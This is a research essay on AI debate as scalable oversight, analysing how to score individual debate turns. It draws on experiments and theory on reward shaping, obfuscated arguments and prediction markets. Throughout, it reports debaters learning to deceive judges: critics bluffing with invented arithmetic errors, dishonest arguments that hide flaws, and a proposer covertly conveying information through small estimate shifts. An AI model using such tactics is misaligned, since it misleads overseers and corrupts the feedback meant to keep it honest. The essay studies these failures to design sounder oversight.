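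Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid this by letting debaters choose their positions, even if both chose the same answer. Debaters are then no longer told to lie, but a critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the proposal still has a reason to attack a correct one.

The debaters' opposed aims also affect how scores combine. Multiplying a PRM's step scores makes sense because one bad step can ruin a solution. But if a developer multiplied the scores of all the turns in a debate, a critic could lower the proposer's score by saying something false.

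### True turns that mislead

A debate turn can be true but irrelevant, or false but effective, like the critique in Arcadia Alignment's experiment that refuted a wrong formula with a wrong calculation. So accurate labels for single statements are less useful in debate than in mathematics, where Zhang and colleagues found that human labels produced the best detectors of mistakes.

*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on debates between people, describes a related problem. Dishonest debaters made arguments in which every claim was correct but the overall implication was misleading. The rules let the honest debater challenge only one claim, and none was false. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims together supported, so that the honest debater could challenge the implication. A grader that checked each statement separately would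 also miss the misleading implication unless it asked this question.

### Errors that neither side can find

The first-error rule works only if someone can find the first error. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an "obfuscated argument". Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are false, and neither debater knows which ones.

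*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. A fast test can show that a large number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can deny this by dividing the possible factors into intervals and claiming that each interval contains none. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

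Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. The debater then splits each assertion again in a similar way, and exactly one of the resulting claims is always false.

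| Rounds of splitting | Claims | False claims | Chance that one random check finds the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% |

This undermines Luo and colleagues' binary search as well as the first-error rule. The search finds a mistake by learning which half of a solution contains it, but in the physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied, nobody could easily tell which half contained the flaw. An answer key would still show that the conclusion was wrong, so feedback on the final result would be right even where every step looked good.

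Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped part of one, and that part already had about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any claim at the end of a branch was whether its probability was about 100 percent or 96 percent. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Rahman and colleagues' model-made step labels disagreed with human grades on about a tenth of steps, and labels like these are far too imprecise for such small differences.

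The evidence for obfuscation comes from human debaters, and Barnes and Christiano didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. It shows that obfuscation can happen, but nobody knows how often training would produce it. Debates about short mathematics solutions probably offer few opportunities for it.

### Choosing the step to check

Despite these differences, debate can itself be a way of supervising steps, in which one debater in effect labels the first error and the judge checks the label. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that a lemma on page 1729 contains the first mistake. The debaters then argue about that lemma until they reach an inference simple enough for the judge to check. If the objection fails, the debater who made it can't move on to another lemma, because it has already claimed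 that the first mistake is in this one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, make this idea exact. Their simplest protocol concerns a calculation with T steps, some of which may require human judgement:

1. The proposer writes out every step of a calculation that it says ends in "yes".
2. The critic names one step as wrong and points to the earlier steps it depends on.
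3. The judge reads only those steps and checks the disputed one. The proposer wins if it is correct, and the critic wins if it is not.

If the right answer is "yes", an honest proposer can write out the true calculation, and every step will pass. If the right answer is "no", any calculation that ends in "yes" contains a wrong step, which an honest critic can find by doing the calculation itself. The costs, up to constant factors, are

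> each honest debater's work: T × log T
>
> the judge's work: L × log T
>
> human judgements: a fixed number, whatever the size of T

where L is the length of a question put to a person. The method is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge need little computation, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. A PRM would have to grade all million steps of a million-step argument, while this judge checks one.

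*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit with s logic gates can solve a problem, a judge needs to read only log(s) + 3 bits of a debate about it. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

The 2024 paper describes its protocols as a kind of process-based feedback, and the tank question shows why. A critic points to the line that crosses out the sixes, the judge sees that the line is invalid, and the critic wins even though the final answer, 25 percent, is correct. But Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, so the same critic should lose under that instruction. So whether debate supervises the process depends on what the judge is asked to decide.

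Checking a single step can also make a judge less likely to wrongly fail a long solution, but this depends on how the step is chosen. If a judge wrongly fails 2 percent of sound steps, a sound fifty-step solution passes 36 percent of the time when the judge checks every step and 98 percent of the time when it checks one at random. A trained critic doesn't choose at random. If the judge's mistakes are predictable, 64 percent of sound fifty-step solutions contain a step that the judge would wrongly fail, and a skilled critic could learn to pick it. The 2024 paper leaves open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions.

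### Judgements that vary between people

The same paper allows for disagreement among people by having the proposer state the probability that a randomly chosen person would answer "yes" to a question. In the paper's example, a model reviews studies of caffeine and learning and estimates that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If the critic disputes the estimate, human raters resolve the dispute.

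This version works well only if small errors in the probabilities have a limited effect on the final result. A constant K measures the effect. An average over many answers has a small K, but whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even can depend on a single person. With the constants in the paper's protocol, a disputed judgement requires

> 192 × (150 × K)² × log 100

samples. This doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it comes to about 20 million when K is 1. The constants serve the proof and nobody tuned them for practical use, so the result is better evidence that the approach can work in principle than a guide to its cost.

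*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a proposer can also use the tolerance for small errors to convey information about an unrelated matter and still win. It shifts its estimates in each round by an amount small enough to pass, and the information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's partial remedy is to check for persistent shifts across several rounds, which a grader that scored each turn separately would miss.

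### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring the proposer to write out the entire argument in a form people could check. For a large change to a program, this would mean documentation complete enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's calculation is short. The debaters then have to break the argument into smaller claims and examine only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible again.

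In the prover-estimator protocol, the critic estimates how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose one of four claims is false and neither debater knows which. The critic gives each claim a 75 percent chance of being true. The proposer must then choose an estimate to challenge and say whether it is too high or too low. The proposer's reward depends on how far off the estimate is, so it gains little from a flaw it can't locate. The critic's turn is useful because its probabilities are reasonable, although it never identifies a wrong step.

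An honest proposer can rely on this protocol only if small errors in the claims can't overturn its conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the same condition in a simpler protocol. The critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, which wins the debate, or picks a claim at random for closer examination, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. Their main example is a conclusion that holds if most of the papers in a field support it:

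| Argument | False claims needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the conclusion | 17 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 2% |
| A chain of 99 steps, all of them necessary | 1 | 1% |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking people questions can do substantially better. An error is therefore easiest to hide in a chain of necessary steps, and most mathematical solutions are such chains. The step graders of 2022 and 2023 could handle them partly because the models that wrote the solutions were not rewarded for hiding mistakes, as a proposer trained against a critic is.

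## When do turn scores change the best strategy in a debate?

Turn scores leave the best strategy unchanged if each player's scores add up to the same total however the debate goes. Most of the obvious ways to score turns don't meet this condition. When Irving and colleagues argued that debate favors honesty, they considered a game in which the verdict is the only reward. Adding other rewards changes the game, so their argument may not apply.

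### Rewards that cancel out

The problem is older than language models. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave the standard solution, now called potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a score. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward:

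> F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A debate is short enough that we can set γ to 1. Riding away from the goal then loses exactly as much reward as riding towards it gains, so riding in a full circle gives no net reward.

In a three-turn debate, let Φ₀ be the potential at the start and Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ the potentials after each turn. The extra rewards add up to

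> (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle cancel for any number of turns. Φ₀ is fixed before the first turn, so it can't affect anyone's choices. The debaters' choices determine how the debate ends, so Φ₃ can affect them. Every final state must therefore have the same potential, such as zero, so that shaping changes every total by the same amount and preserves the ranking of strategies.

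The potential doesn't have to be accurate, because the guarantee holds for any potential, even one that changes during training (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). But Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward that isn't potential-based can lead to a worse strategy unless the developer knows more about the task.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that a learner can favor a worse ending when final states keep their potential. In one example, the first ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the learner gets 110 for reaching the first and 1,000 for reaching the second.

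A developer could easily make this mistake in a debate by rewarding the proposer for every change in the judge's confidence, including the last. Suppose a win also earns 1 and a loss 0. A safe strategy always wins, with the judge's confidence ending at 0.55. A risky strategy wins 80 percent of debates, with confidence ending at 0.99, and loses the rest, with confidence ending at 0.40. On the verdict alone, the safe strategy earns an average of 1.00 and the risky one 0.80. Adding the final confidence raises these averages to 1.55 and 1.67, so the risky strategy earns more. The starting confidence must still be subtracted from both totals, but it is the same for each strategy and doesn't change which earns more.

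### Shaping with more than one player

In a game, a player's best strategy depends on what the other players do. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the equilibria, however many players receive it. If every other player's strategy is fixed, shaping changes a player's total reward only by the starting potential, so that player's best reply stays the same.

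Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, let each player have a different potential and proved that no other form of added reward preserves the equilibria of every game. A developer could therefore set the proposer's potential to the judge's confidence in the proposer, and the critic's to the negative of that confidence. Devlin and Kudenko's proof assumes that play never ends. Grześ showed that in a game that ends, a high potential on a final state can create a new equilibrium.

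Devlin and Kudenko also tested shaping on a small game with two learners. The first learner chose between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky branch, where the two earned 10 if they picked the same action and lost 10 otherwise. They reached the best outcome 72 percent of the time without extra rewards, 100 percent with a helpful potential, and 0 percent with a misleading one. With the misleading potential, they settled on the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. They settled on the losing outcome only when the researchers added bonuses that weren't potential differences, including 30 for reaching the state where they lost 10.

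Shaping can therefore change which equilibrium the learners reach. This matters less in debate, because a player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues also hoped that debaters would be honest in every equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches any equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of equilibrium by matching debaters from different points in training against each other. The proposer seemed to stop improving after about 40 percent of training and the critic after about 25 percent, and they found no clear cycles in which old strategies started winning again. The debaters may have been near an equilibrium, or they may just have stopped learning.

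### Three ways to pay for the same debate

Suppose the proposer in the tank debate writes that 16/64 = 1/4, so the tank is 25 percent full, but leaves out the working. The judge's confidence in the proposer rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The critic objects that the proposer may have just crossed out the sixes, and confidence falls to 0.35. In the rebuttal, the proposer divides both numbers by 16, and confidence rises to 0.60.

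In a sounder debate, the proposer shows the division from the start. Confidence again rises to 0.70. The critic finds only a quibble, which lowers confidence to 0.65, and the rebuttal restores it to 0.70.

If the verdict is the judge's final confidence, a developer could pay the debaters in any of these ways:

| Payment rule | Missing step: proposer | Missing step: critic | Sounder debate: proposer | Sounder debate: critic |
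|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Every change in confidence, instead of the verdict | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Only changes on a player's own turns | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

When the developer rewards every change in confidence, the proposer in the debate with the missing step receives 0.20 − 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.10. This equals the verdict minus the starting confidence of 0.50, so the best strategy is the same as under the verdict. Potential-based shaping gives the same rewards. If the developer keeps the verdict and sets the final potential to zero, the proposer receives 0.60 from the verdict at the rebuttal and loses the remaining potential of 0.35, which is again a reward of 0.25.

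Rewarding each debater only for changes on its own turns means that neither is penalized for what the opponent wrote, which seems fairer. However, the proposer now earns 0.45 for the debate with the missing step and only 0.25 for the sounder one, although the sounder one has the better verdict. The game is also no longer zero-sum, since the two debaters together earn 0.80 in one debate and 0.30 in the other.

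The reason is clear if the proposer's pay is written another way:

> own-turn pay = (final confidence − starting confidence) + (confidence lost to the critique)

This gives the proposer 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 in the debate with the missing step and 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 in the sounder one. The rule gives back to the proposer whatever the critique took away, so a proposer can score higher by leaving out a step and supplying it later than by writing a complete solution. Google DeepMind's team keeps only the proposal at deployment, so under this rule its users would get the version with the missing step.

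The critic's incentives change too, because it no longer loses anything when a rebuttal succeeds. Suppose it can choose between a dramatic objection, which lowers confidence in the proposer from 0.70 to 0.35 before the rebuttal restores it to 0.60, and a solid one, which lowers it to 0.45 before the rebuttal raises it to 0.48. The solid objection is better for the critic under the verdict, by 0.52 to 0.40, but the dramatic one is better under own-turn scoring, by 0.35 to 0.25. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained already bluffed when the verdict was their main reward, and they would have more reason to bluff under this rule.

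Both debaters would gain from large swings in confidence. If it went from 0.50 to 0.90, then to 0.20 and finally to 0.70, the proposer would earn 0.90 and the critic 0.70, but the verdict would be the same as in the sounder debate. In self-play, a model could learn to provide openings in one role and exploit them in the other.

Own-turn reward also gives the rebuttal a lot of weight. In the debate with the missing step, the proposer's total reward is 0.45, and 0.25 of that comes from the rebuttal, although Elasky and colleagues found in their experiments that rebuttals made no measurable difference to the verdict.

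A developer could keep the verdict and add own-turn pay with a small weight α. The sounder debate then earns more as long as

> 0.70 + 0.25α > 0.60 + 0.45α

which holds for any α below 0.5. But a smaller weight only narrows the range of cases that go wrong. If the verdicts were 0.70 and 0.69 and the other numbers stayed about the same, a weight of 0.1 would be enough to reverse the ranking.

An even narrower version scores each turn only on its own change and gives it no credit for anything later. The proposal would then score 0.20 in both debates, so the proposer would have no reason to prepare for the critique. For the proposal, this is the same as training on the judge's first impression with no critic.

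### A test for any turn score

Own-turn reward can be written as a difference in potential. In a debate, the state is the whole transcript so far, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) confirms that a potential may depend on the whole history. We can therefore define the proposer's potential as the total own-turn reward it has received so far, which makes each reward a difference in potential. Own-turn reward breaks the theorem's rule only at the end, where the potential is 0.45 after one debate and 0.25 after the other instead of zero after both.

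Turn scores may change the best strategy only if a debater's scores can add up to different totals in different debates. A developer can prevent any turn score from changing the best strategy by subtracting the debater's accumulated total at the end, but then the scores no longer affect the debater's total reward.

### A precedent in prediction markets

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) analyses a similar payment rule in prediction markets, where traders take turns changing a forecast and each is paid for its own changes once the outcome is known. Under a common formula, a trader who moves an event's probability from p to q earns log(q/p) if the event happens. A trader who can move only once does best by reporting its true belief, but one who can move again may gain by misleading the others first.

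Suppose a trader knows that an event will happen, and the forecast is 0.50. Moving it straight to 1 earns 0.69. The trader could instead lower it to 0.20, which costs 0.92. If someone else takes this as evidence and lowers the forecast to 0.10, the first trader can then raise it to 1 and earn 2.30, for a net gain of 1.39. If nobody else trades in between, the trader nets 0.69, the same as from trading honestly. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) describes the same pattern for a related kind of market: a trader gains nothing by splitting a trade into two consecutive ones, but can gain by trading both before and after someone else.

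This kind of bluff is risky in a market because the next trader may correct the forecast. In a debate, the developer trains the critic to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer, so the proposer can expect a drop in confidence that it can later reverse. A real event also settles a market, whereas a debater's reward for its own turn depends only on the judge. Even a debater with a single turn would therefore have a reason to persuade the judge, but not necessarily to be honest.

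Whether traders in a market have reason to bluff depends on how their information relates to the outcome. Chen and colleagues found that honest trading is the only equilibrium when traders hold separate clues to a fact that is already settled, such as whether a factory used good materials. Honest trading isn't an equilibrium when independent pieces of information together determine the outcome, as votes do in an election. They proposed paying less for later trades to reduce the opportunity to bluff.

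The same remedy would help less in a debate. If the rebuttal's change has weight w, the proposer gets 0.20 + 0.25w in the debate with the missing step and 0.20 + 0.05w in the sounder debate. The debate with the missing step gives the proposer a higher score unless w is zero, in which case the proposer has no reason to write a good rebuttal.

Rewarding changes in belief is safer when the right answer is known and nobody is arguing against it. *CIGPO* (2026) trains an agent that reads evidence over several turns. It rewards each turn for raising the probability that a fixed model gives the correct answer, and rewards the final answer separately. The rewards for reading don't cancel completely, but the remainder rewards finding evidence for the right answer. If the rewards were based on a judge's confidence instead, the remainder would reward finding whatever persuades the judge.

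### Rating each turn

A simpler method is to have a grader rate every turn and add up the ratings. This rewards extra turns, much as summing step scores rewards extra steps. A second rebuttal that only repeats the first still raises the total if its rating is above zero. A reward based on changes in the judge's confidence would be zero for this turn, unless the repetition persuaded the judge.

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater resigns when it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. If a debater's score were the sum of its turn ratings, resigning would forfeit the rating for every later turn, so it would do better to keep talking until it reached the limit.

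Fixing the number of turns prevents this, but summed ratings can still favour the wrong debate. Suppose the rating after each turn is the judge's current confidence in the proposer:

| Confidence after each turn | Sum of ratings | Sum of changes from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.10 |
| 0.60, 0.50, 0.65 | 1.75 | +0.15 |

The proposer earns more from the debate it loses, because it was far ahead after its proposal. A proposer trained this way would learn to make proposals that look strong at first, even if the critic could easily expose their flaws.

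### What shaping leaves in place

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best strategy, so it can't correct a judge's mistakes. If a false critique reliably persuades the judge, and the judge's confidence is the potential, the critic gets credit for the falsehood immediately instead of at the end, and may learn to use it sooner. Likewise, if impersonating the judge is a proposer's most rewarding strategy without shaping, it remains so with shaping.

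A more reliable turn grader wouldn't solve this. Even if the potential came from a perfect test of honesty, shaping would have to cancel any credit for an honest turn by the end of the debate. A turn score that makes honesty the better strategy when the verdict alone doesn't must therefore change the game. The equilibrium argument for the original game then no longer shows that the new one rewards honesty.

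Shaping can still make learning faster. In Devlin and Kudenko's experiment, learners took about 29,000 episodes to settle without shaping and 10,000 with the misleading potential, although the faster learners settled on a less rewarding outcome. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the effect. For several algorithms that learn the value of each action, shaping is equivalent to starting with different estimates of those values.

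According to Lu and colleagues, the best potential is each player's expected result under equilibrium play, because it shows a move's long-term value immediately. The judge's current confidence can be a poor substitute. In the vacation debate, the passport objection would sharply lower confidence in Bali, but a potential that already accounted for the expedited service would hardly change. Rollouts could give a better estimate of the expected result, and the change in that estimate after a turn would be the turn's advantage.

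How much speed a debate developer would gain depends on the training method. With shaping, a debater's total reward from a given turn onwards is

> verdict − potential just before the turn

In Kenton and colleagues' method, the potential before the turn is the same for every version being compared, so if the algorithm subtracts the average, the potential cancels out and shaping changes nothing. Shaping could help when a developer compares turns from separate debates. Two rebuttals might both end with confidence at 0.60, one after raising it from 0.35 and the other after lowering it from 0.65. Both get the same reward from the verdict, while shaping gives them +0.25 and −0.05.

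Methods for training language models often apply the theorem loosely. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts and turns their differences into advantages. *TACO* (2026) uses potential differences with GRPO. It uses the theorem to support this design but does not treat it as a guarantee, partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also gives up the strict guarantee, because good potentials are hard to find for complex tasks and frequent feedback is useful even without the guarantee.

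Developers sometimes want to change which strategy earns the most reward. *Tev* (2026) lets failed attempts keep credit for partial progress, so a model can learn from tasks it never completes. Any successful attempt still earns more than any failed one, which limits the distortion. The penalty that Kenton and colleagues used to enforce their word limit also isn't cancelled at the end of the debate, since cancelling it would make it useless.

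## What do the results predict for each way of scoring a turn?

Most ways of scoring turns would probably teach debaters the same behaviour as the verdict does, or worse behaviour, because they depend on the same judge. Checking whether each turn's claims are true could add information the verdict lacks, but only if the checker is more reliable than the judge. These predictions, and the more specific ones below, are inferences from work on reasoning steps and from debate experiments that tested something else. Each is relative to a run with the same debaters, judge and computing budget that uses the debate's verdict as the score for every turn.

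### One false critique, scored five ways

Suppose the proposer answers the tank question by dividing 16 and 64 by 16, which gives 1/4, or 25 percent. The critic replies in bold capitals that the question asks how much of the tank is empty, so the proposer has misread it and the answer must be 75 percent. The accusation is false, but Kenton and colleagues saw critics learn to make accusations like it. The proposer then quotes the question and repeats the division. The judge's confidence in the proposer starts at 0.50, rises to 0.80 after the proposal, falls to 0.30 after the critique and recovers only to 0.40 after the proposer's reply, so the critic wins.

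The table shows the score each turn might get under five ways of scoring. The last column shows the score the critic would have got for admitting that the solution was correct. All the numbers are made up.

| Turn score | Proposal | False critique | Rebuttal | Concession instead of the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Change in the judge's belief | +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
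| Average verdict over rollouts | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.30 |
| Truth of the turn's claims | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for winning, plus the truth score if the speaker wins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rollout row shows how much the turn improves the average verdict for the speaker. The critic averages 0.65 in debates that continue from the false critique, compared with 0.40 across all critiques of this proposal, so the critique's score is +0.25.

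Training makes a critique more likely if it scores higher than the alternatives at the same point, so the false critique has to be compared with the concession. Only the truth check scores the concession higher, although the direct rating could too, depending on what the grader likes.

### Rating each turn directly

The obvious precedent for rating a turn directly is the use of PRM scores in mathematics, where models trained on the scores learned to split, merge and pad their steps. A fixed number of turns and a word limit would prevent most of this in a debate, but debaters could still learn to write in a style that the grader rates highly. Ratings would probably rise throughout training, while the proposals would peak at a lower accuracy, or get worse sooner, than if the debaters were trained on the judge's verdict. Unlike the judge, a grader that rates a turn as it arrives hasn't read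 the opponent's reply.

A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that debaters would find such weaknesses easily. When the team trained on only a fifth of the questions, the reward on new questions fell much more with an answer key than with the judge. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question, so a trick that fools the judge once is likely to work again. The same would probably be true of a turn grader, which would also be exposed to each debater's tricks more than once per debate.

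Another of their experiments tested whether a weak judge does better when it can check a solution one short step at a time. They had the proposer write its solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, and penalised it for breaking the format. Accuracy improved more slowly than with ordinary solutions, peaked lower and then fell faster, and the judge's votes became less reliable. The team suspected that the format took up capacity the model needed for reasoning, but they didn't study the solutions in detail.

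This counts against the idea that a weak judge becomes harder to fool when it reads an argument in small steps. But it doesn't test step rewards or turn scores, because the judge still voted once on the whole solution. There was also no critic, and the length limits alone may have caused the worse result.

Comparing turns with one another may be no safer than rating them on a scale. In a preliminary run, again without a critic, the team showed the judge two whole solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than before, because the judge's preference depended partly on things other than correctness.

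The only direct evidence from debate is a 2023 experiment in which Radhakrishnan added a quality score to each speech, and it made no clear difference. A debate run trained on turn ratings would refute the prediction if its proposals were as accurate as those from a run trained on the verdict, and stayed accurate for as long.

### Paying for changes in belief

Several methods for training agents reward each turn for making the correct answer seem more likely. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes one for agents that use tools over many turns. The method measures how much each turn changes the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and it rewards the last turn for the final result. *CIGPO* describes a similar method that gives a turn no credit for what later turns achieve.

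Both methods require a known correct answer, so in a debate without an answer key they would reward persuading the judge instead. *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, which also uses known answers, gives larger rewards in later rounds because those rounds are closer to the final result. In debate, this would put the most weight on the turns that users never see.

If every change in the judge's confidence counts toward both debaters' rewards, the best strategy is the same as when they are rewarded for the verdict, so scoring turns should at most speed up learning. If each debater is rewarded only for its own turns, proposals should become less complete and the judge's confidence should swing more during debates. This second prediction would be wrong if debaters trained this way made proposals as complete and accurate as those of debaters trained on the verdict, and the judge's confidence swung no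 more.

Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three pairs of models where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of the judge's verdicts unchanged. The critic's first message accounted for the whole improvement. Rebuttals would therefore receive almost no reward of this kind on average, although a particular rebuttal could still matter a lot.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added three pairs of models on competition mathematics, with more than 700 problems for each pair. The table gives the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong solutions.

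| Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The critique helped only the first judge. The post also counts the second pair as a success for debate, because it compares the full debate with a proposer that defends its answer at length without a critic. That one-sided defence left the second pair's judge with a score of 0.682, lower than when it read the solution alone. The rebuttals seem to have made the weakest judge perform worse.

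The judge also tended to follow the critic when the critic was wrong. For the first pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For the other two pairs, recall fell by 25 and 34 points. Some of the drop is because critics make mistakes on harder problems, where the judge would struggle anyway. But rewarding a critic for moving the judge's belief would often mean rewarding it for being wrong.

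This is hard to reconcile with the finding that judges in the successful pairs usually check the critic's claims. In the code experiments, reviewers found this checking in 98 percent of the first pair's full debates, but that figure covers only debates in which the judge reached the correct verdict, so it doesn't show what the judge did when a critic misled it. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges approving whatever a more capable critic says.

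These critics could agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained them to win. Julian Michael, who worked on the 2024 debate-training experiment with Arnesen and Rein, objected in a comment that the setup sounded more like a grader with extra scaffolding than adversarial debate. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the numbers would hold for trained critics. Elasky and colleagues also point out that a rebuttal with no effect on the verdict could still help in training. With Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, training produced better proposals when it included a rebuttal.

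### Averaging the verdict over rollouts

Debate researchers already use this design, and its closest precedent is Math-Shepherd. The design estimates the same quantity as a shared verdict, with less noise from the other turns. It should therefore lead to about the same behaviour after fewer debates, without making critics more honest. The benefit should be small in three-turn debates and larger in longer ones.

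An experiment on deliberately misaligned debaters supports the last part. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a wrong final answer, and in some runs also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. The proposer soon ignored its instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. With the weakened judge, however, the critic invented arithmetic errors that the judge believed, and training didn't correct this. The proposals still improved about as much as they did against an ordinary critic.

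Their method is already a simple form of rollout scoring, and bluffing continued because the bluffs won. Using more rollouts per critique would only measure more precisely how well the bluffs worked.

The case for longer exchanges rests on cooperative work such as *PROVE* (2026), which trains pairs of agents over a series of episodes. An attempt can contain hundreds of messages, private reflections and other model calls, but only two verdicts per episode, one from each agent. A single reward for the whole attempt would give very little information about most of these turns. The method therefore gives each turn the reward of the result it affects, and compares it only with the same turn in other attempts. An agent gets credit for a correct rejection even if the two agents colluded during the rest of the attempt.

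One part of the scheme would fail in a debate. Because a message affects what both agents can verify, *PROVE* gives it the average of their two rewards. In a debate where the proposer gets r and the critic gets the rest, that average is

> (r + (1 − r)) / 2 = 1/2

for every message, whatever it contains, so neither debater would learn anything from it.

A large improvement in three-turn debates, a clear fall in false critiques, or no benefit in debates of ten or more turns would count against the prediction.

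### Checking whether the claims are true

In mathematics, graders learned to find mistakes best when trained on human labels for each step, and a truth check would apply the same idea to debate turns. Critics would most likely stop inventing quotations and errors, and make more objections that are true but unimportant. Proposals should improve if the checker is right about disputed claims more often than the judge. If the checker is another model with weaknesses similar to the judge's, debaters would learn to exploit both.

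Kenton and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on this. They kept the proposer's model fixed, trained only the critic, and used the answer key to reward it in one of two ways:

- The critic got a reward for correctly classifying a solution as right or wrong.
- The critic got a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its message.

The critic learned the first task fairly well, which shows that the model could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. It learned the second only slowly. The team suggests that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too hard to persuade.

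The critic therefore seems to learn to be accurate more easily than it learns to persuade this judge of the truth, which favours scoring a critique on its accuracy rather than its effect on the judge. But the two rewards measure different tasks, and the team warns against comparing them directly. Neither experiment scored individual turns of a debate. The critic wrote only one message, and its reward depended on whether the whole solution had the right answer, not on whether its objections were real, so it could be rewarded for correctly rejecting a solution even if it invented the reason.

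Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, dealt with exactly this problem. They trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and gives it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had already given each training proof a score s. At first the verifier's reward, apart from a check of its format, was

> 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could receive full reward for scoring a bad proof 0 while describing errors that weren't there. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented errors could receive no reward.

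On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores did not change. The meta-verifier that rated the analyses had also supplied the training reward, so the ratings may overstate the improvement. If the result carries over to debate, a truth check would make critiques more honest without necessarily making the critic better at recognising wrong answers.

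The method also shows that checking a critique can take less work than writing one. To label new proofs, Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a fault. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses agreed on, or full marks if the checks confirmed no reported fault. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

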